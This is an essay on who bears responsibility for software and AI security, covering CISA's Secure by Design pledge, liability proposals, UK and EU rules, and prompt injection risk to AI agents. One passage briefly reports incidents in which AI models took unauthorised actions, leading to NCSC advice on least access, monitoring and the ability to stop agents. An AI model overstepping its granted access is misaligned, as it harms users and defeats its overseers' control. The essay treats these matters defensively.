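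The labels follow the 2023 guidelines closely, since they disclose the risk and the user has to turn the feature on. Lockdown Mode fits them less well. The agencies' general rule was that the most secure option should be the default, but Lockdown Mode is an extra that cautious customers must find and switch on, much like the hardening guides the agencies had wanted to replace. OpenAI could point to a looser passage in the same guidelines, which asks only for a default that is "broadly secure against common threats". It could also fairly say that many people would switch off a default that removed live web access.

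Disclosure can also shift risk to users. According to OpenAI's *Elevated Risk labels*, the company offers the labelled features outside its standard warranties, and people should turn them on only if they are comfortable with the additional risks. The agencies had written about who should protect, warn and advise, but had not settled who pays when an attack succeeds, so a provider can follow their rule on disclosure and still leave the user with the loss.

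The Decoder's *OpenAI admits prompt injection may never be fully solved* objects to OpenAI's comparison of prompt injection with online scams. It argues that the comparison shifts responsibility onto users, because people can learn to recognise a scam but only OpenAI can find a technical fix for its models. This is a fair complaint about spotting attacks, since users cannot be expected to notice hidden text on a page that the agent reads for them. It is less convincing about access, because someone who decides not to connect a bank account limits the possible damage without understanding anything about language models. Users can reasonably be responsible for such choices if the provider has explained them.

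Organisations that run AI agents, systems that carry out tasks with little supervision, now have considerably more to do than that. *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), by the Australian Signals Directorate, CISA, the NCSC and others, divides the work among developers, vendors and operators, and advises using agents only for low-risk tasks. In August 2026, after several incidents in which AI models took unauthorised actions, the NCSC told organisations not to rely solely on the safeguards built into a model, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Urges Stronger Controls for Agentic AI Systems* (2026). It also told them to give each agent only the access its task requires, name someone responsible for it, monitor what it does and be able to stop it at once. A clinic that let an agent run its calendar would need a staff member who could do all this, or a supplier who had agreed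 to do it.

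## What makes AI developers accept the responsibility

The 2023 guidelines are voluntary, and following them costs money. A provider that follows them anyway must expect some return from customers, courts or governments, or think it right. Ollie Whitehouse, the NCSC's chief technology officer, doubted that customers offer much return. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *Current Market Forces Disincentivizing Cybersecurity, Says NCSC CTO*, he told the 2024 CyberUK conference that companies know how to build secure technology but the market gives them no incentive to do it. "Value and cost are still the primary drivers in the market," he said.

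In May 2026, on a podcast by two former White House officials, Easterly called software a credence good, an economist's term for a product whose quality buyers cannot judge for themselves (Sullivan and Finer, 2026, *America's Cybersecurity Crisis Starts With Software*). Buyers who cannot tell secure software from insecure software do not know what to ask for, so a maker that spends more on security earns nothing extra. The same goes for AI. A buyer can see within an hour which of two chatbots writes better, but not which one resists prompt injection better.

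Software companies dispute this, arguing in The Record's *The struggle for software liability* that insecure products already lose them customers and damage their reputation, and that customers can negotiate security terms. Security experts replied that few customers have the bargaining power or knowledge to make demands. The experts are more convincing about small buyers such as the clinic. A bank the size of J.P. Morgan has more bargaining power, and Easterly praised its security chief for an open letter urging suppliers to put secure design ahead of new features.

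### The Secure by Design pledge

CISA launched its Secure by Design pledge in May 2024 with 68 signers. Under the terms in CISA's *Secure by Design Pledge*, each signer promises a good-faith effort over the following year towards seven goals:

1. Get more customers to use multi-factor login.
2. Reduce the use of default passwords that every copy of a product shares.
3. Reduce one or more whole classes of flaw, such as SQL injection.
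4. Get customers to install more security patches.
5. Publish a policy that lets outsiders test products and report flaws without fear of a lawsuit.
6. Describe flaws accurately and promptly in the industry's public catalogue.
7. Give customers better evidence of intrusions, for example through activity logs.

The pledge has no legal force. Signers may begin with a few products and choose their own measures of progress. CISA encourages a company that makes no progress to explain why, but it does not enforce the pledge or verify what signers report. Only the fifth goal requires a particular document within the year, so it is the easiest for an outsider to check. Cybersecurity Dive reported that CISA originally wanted firmer commitments and that industry executives resisted.

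CISA's Secure by Design pledge had 248 signers six months after its launch, according to The Record's *CISA's Jack Cable on secure-by-design pledge progress*. CISA's *Secure by Design Pledge Signers* gives the total as 267, while *CISA Pledge Adds Vendor Review Signal*, a July 2026 blog post by the security firm Bright Defense, gives it as 367. The difference of exactly 100 between the last two totals looks like a typing error, though the list may have grown.

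The pledge covers business software, including cloud services, so a company that sells businesses access to a model could sign. Signers include Microsoft, Amazon Web Services, IBM, Google and Scale AI, which supplies training data to AI developers. OpenAI and Anthropic are not on CISA's list. None of the pledge's seven goals deals specifically with models, so a signer could meet them all without doing anything about poisoned training data or prompt injection.

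There is little evidence of results. Jack Cable, a CISA adviser who helped to run the pledge, told The Record in October 2024 that signers had published "maybe 15 or so" concrete reports, and that the progress in them had exceeded expectations. CISA's *Secure by Design Progress Reports* links to material from ten companies. The best of this material describes changed defaults. For example, Snowflake, which stores data for other businesses, said it would block password-only logins by November 2025. Other claims measure effort, such as Microsoft's statement, quoted by Bright Defense, that it had put the equivalent of 34,000 full-time engineers on security for 11 months. The October 2023 guide had advised makers not to judge themselves by that kind of figure.

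Cable said that if a company signed the pledge but reported no progress, CISA would keep it on the list so the public could see that. He also said CISA wanted a civil-society group to review progress independently. It is still hard to tell how many signers would have made the same changes without the pledge.

At a congressional hearing in December 2024, published as the House Committee on Homeland Security's *Design vs. Default* (2025), the Republican chairman Andrew Garbarino said the initiative had worked because it was voluntary, and that making it compulsory would lose the companies' cooperation. Bennie Thompson, the committee's senior Democrat, wanted the hearing to examine the limits of a programme with no enforcement. Garbarino's point explains why so many companies signed, but not what would make a reluctant company do what it signed up to do.

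### Liability and purchasing

Before the pledge existed, Easterly had asked for something firmer. The Washington Post's *Make companies liable for software insecurity, top cybersecurity official says* (2023) describes the legislation she proposed at Carnegie Mellon. It would stop software makers from disclaiming liability in their contracts, set higher standards of care for software in certain critical infrastructure, and create a safe harbour to legally protect companies that develop and maintain their software securely but still suffer a break-in.

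Easterly kept to this position in January 2024, when she told a congressional committee that the standard of care should be measurable (Assured, 2024). That August, at the Black Hat security conference, she again backed legislation to create a liability regime (Mitchell, 2024, *Easterly pushes for software 'liability regime'*).

The main difficulty is deciding which flaws a maker should be held responsible for. All large programs have some, so a law that punished every flaw would punish every maker. Jim Dempsey, a policy adviser at Stanford, asked "How buggy is too buggy?" and found that the question arises under warranty, negligence and product liability law alike.

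In *Standards for Software Liability*, Dempsey proposes combining a minimum standard with a safe harbour. Schneier summarises the proposal in *On Software Liabilities*. The minimum standard would rule out flaws so well known and easy to find that no product should ship with them, and Dempsey would draw it from an existing public list of common weaknesses. A maker whose product fell below it would be liable however careful its procedures had been. For flaws between these and the ones no maker could reasonably have found, a maker could escape or limit liability by showing that it had followed good development practices.

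So the software firm in the clinic example would have no excuse for leaving an SQL injection flaw in its login page. It could cite its careful testing in its defense if an attacker combined several obscure errors that the testing had missed.

This is a good answer for ordinary software, though Robert Thau, a reader of Schneier's blog, pointed out that a maker can understand a kind of flaw without being able to detect every instance of it. Prompt injection is harder to deal with. Everyone in the industry knows about it, which suggests that it belongs in the minimum standard, but nobody can fully remove it. Including it might make every product built on a language model defective, while leaving it out would let careless providers escape liability. A better rule would probably be based on containment, and would hold the firm liable for giving the booking assistant access to every patient's record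 when it needed only one.

Other critics doubt that courts can find the right defendant. Chris Wysopal, who founded the security company Veracode, asked whether to blame the company that suffered the break-in, the maker of the flawed product or the maker of the security tools that missed the attack. Schneier had argued in 2003 that courts already divide blame among drivers, car makers and road designers, and could do the same here. He objected to the owner of the network carrying all of the cost, but he did not want the vendor to carry all of the liability either.

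Trade groups also warn that lawyers would take up engineers' time, and that it is unfair to punish makers for what criminals do deliberately. Lipner (2024), in *Incentives for Improving Software Security*, agrees that users are badly placed to bear the liability, but thinks lawsuits are the wrong remedy and would rather have makers disclose how they build their software. Chinmayi Sharma, a law professor, told The Record that lawsuits had not destroyed the car industry. Her example refutes the most extreme warnings, but not Lipner's argument that disclosure might achieve more.

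No general liability law has followed. Lawmakers and officials have adopted about 80% of the 82 recommendations from the Cyberspace Solarium Commission, which Congress created, but not its recommendation for such a law. Easterly said in May 2026 that the country had still never passed one. A future law might also miss much of AI, because companies usually rent out models as an online service. Congress would probably have to classify software as a product before product-liability suits could succeed.

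Governments and large companies can put pressure on suppliers without a new law by refusing to buy from those that don't meet their terms. CISA published advice for buyers, "Secure by Demand", in August 2024, and federal rules required certain suppliers to attest that they used secure development practices. Buyers can include requirements for AI in their contracts, which bind the suppliers that sign them. Smaller customers benefit only if the supplier makes the improvement in the product that everyone gets.

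### British standards and European law

The British government's AI Cyber Security Code of Practice, published in January 2025, is voluntary. Its 13 principles range from designing a system to disposing of its data and models. Under the code, developers should assess threats, secure their supply chains, document their data, models and prompts, test before release and keep monitoring afterwards.

Unlike the 2023 guidelines, the code also gives duties directly to "system operators", the organisations that embed or deploy an AI system. The clinic would therefore have some duties of its own, whereas under the guidelines its duties depended on the software firm's list.

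ETSI, a European standards body, turned the code into a technical specification in 2025 and then into a full European standard, EN 304 223. Companies don't have to follow it, but a buyer can now cite it in a contract instead of negotiating each protection, and a court could consult it when deciding what a careful AI developer does. The standard could supply part of what Dempsey found missing for ordinary software.

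The European Union's Cyber Resilience Act, adopted in 2024, makes security a legal duty for the makers of most hardware and software on the EU market. Since 11 September 2026, they have had to report flaws that attackers are exploiting. From 11 December 2027, they must also meet the act's main requirements, which include secure default settings and security updates throughout a support period, normally at least five years. Fines can reach €15 million or 2.5% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

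The act applies to AI inside such products but generally leaves out standalone online services. It would cover a phone app with a built-in model, but mostly not a chatbot that people use only through a browser.

### Users' own lapses

Makers sometimes reply that customers are to blame for break-ins. *AI and Cybersecurity* (2026), by GAO, the office that audits the US government for Congress, describes a February 2026 case that seems to support them. An attacker with little skill used several commercial AI services to run a widespread campaign. The attacker reportedly used passwords stolen in earlier incidents to get into devices. The devices had weak passwords, and their owners had not enabled multi-factor login.

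The owners could have prevented this, but whoever designed a device that accepts a weak password and works without a second proof of identity could have prevented it for every owner at once. The pledge's first two goals address almost exactly these failings. Eric Swalwell, the senior Democrat on the subcommittee that held the 2024 hearing, accepted that training users has its place but said that "humans are fallible" and that asking consumers to hold off criminal gangs and hostile states was "a doomed strategy".

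He was right about the defaults. Still, an owner who knows that a password has leaked and keeps using it shares some of the blame, whatever the default settings. Weak passwords are an old problem, but the case also shows that people who once lacked the skill to exploit them on this scale can now pay for AI that supplies it.

### American policy since 2025

The pledge lost its organisers soon after the change of administration. Cable left CISA as President Biden's term ended. Bob Lord and Lauren Zabierek, who led the Secure by Design programme, announced in April 2025 that they were taking the Trump administration's offer of deferred resignation.

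By then, companies had been complaining that CISA was overstepping its role and effectively regulating software. In March 2025 BSA, the main software trade group, asked the White House to "end the use of quasi-regulatory actions in cybersecurity", without naming the programme. The complaint has some merit, since Cable openly hoped that a public list would expose companies that made no progress. But a company faced no fine if it declined to sign, or signed and did nothing. CISA's acting director, Bridget Bean, responded to doubts about the programme by saying the agency would keep urging companies to build secure products "instead of passing the cost of poorly designed products on to consumers". She added that the agency's approach would evolve.

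CISA has since lost influence on AI as well. Geller (2026), in *As the White House touts its AI task force*, found that the agency had no visible part in the group President Trump set up that autumn. Experts told him that without CISA, the group might struggle to work with the operators of power, water and other critical infrastructure.

Much of the federal effort now concerns those operators rather than the makers of their software. Directives in 2026 pressed operators to patch faster. *Making AI Work for Cyber Defenders*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, urges every business that uses software to strengthen its defences, ideally within months. In November the task force discussed how to get infrastructure companies to describe attacks without fearing legal consequences, according to The Express Tribune's *Trump's AI task force met Thursday, discussed AI-powered cyberattacks* (2026).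 These measures are sensible when AI lets attackers find flaws quickly, but they are also the clean-up work that Easterly complained about in 2023.

Leading AI developers have accepted some outside testing, which the pledge never required. Easterly told Sullivan and Finer that the developers had voluntarily given both a testing centre in the Commerce Department and Britain's AI Security Institute access to their new models, so that officials could learn how powerful the models were. Testing for that does not measure how well a model protects the customers who use it.

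British policy has stayed closer to the 2023 approach. The NCSC still publishes advice on AI, and the government's written code for AI developers is still voluntary. But the NCSC too has turned towards operators, as its August 2026 warning about relying on a model's built-in safeguards showed.

### Could AI make security cheaper?

Easterly now puts much of her hope in AI. In her Foreign Affairs essay *The End of Cybersecurity*, she argues that rewriting the old code that critical infrastructure runs on was long too expensive to make business sense, and that AI could change that. SC Media's *Expert says AI could make cybersecurity teams obsolete* reports that she told a conference AI "will lead to the end of cybersecurity", provided that people build, deploy and govern it securely. She meant that break-ins would become rare enough to surprise people.

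In May 2026, she told Sullivan and Finer that ransomware, in which criminals lock up a victim's data and demand payment, could be a "shocking anomaly" within two or three years. She had been talking to people who used Anthropic's Mythos and OpenAI's GPT-5.5-Cyber, two models that find flaws in code very quickly. She admired both companies for first releasing the models only to selected defenders, which no regulation had required. She also expected hostile states to have similar models within a year, and she expected serious disruption before things improved, because finding flaws is easier than fixing them.

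The restricted releases are a partial exception to Easterly's account of the market, since two competing companies held back products they could have sold more widely. But they did it to keep attackers from using the models, which is different from protecting the customers who use them. Easterly still said that AI labs have "a real burden they should be bearing" to build their systems with security as the top priority.

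GAO supports part of her case. It reported in November 2026 that defenders can use generative AI to find flaws in source code. But it also reported that there are no widely accepted criteria for judging how well such tools work, and that experts named cost among the obstacles to adopting them. Any savings from using AI therefore have to be weighed against its cost.

Even so, cheaper repairs would weaken the oldest excuse for shipping insecure software. They would also matter in court if a liability law ever passed. In a well-known American test of negligence, a company is at fault if it skips a precaution whose burden *B* is smaller than the probability of harm *P* multiplied by the loss *L*:

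*B* < *P* × *L*

When engineers had to rewrite old code by hand, *B* was often too large. If AI lowers *B*, as Easterly expects, and also raises *P* by helping attackers, both changes make it harder to defend a maker that skips the work.

AI developers would see the saving in the ordinary code around a model, such as the part of the booking assistant that controls whose appointments it may open. Better code there would not stop the model from following instructions hidden in a patient's message.
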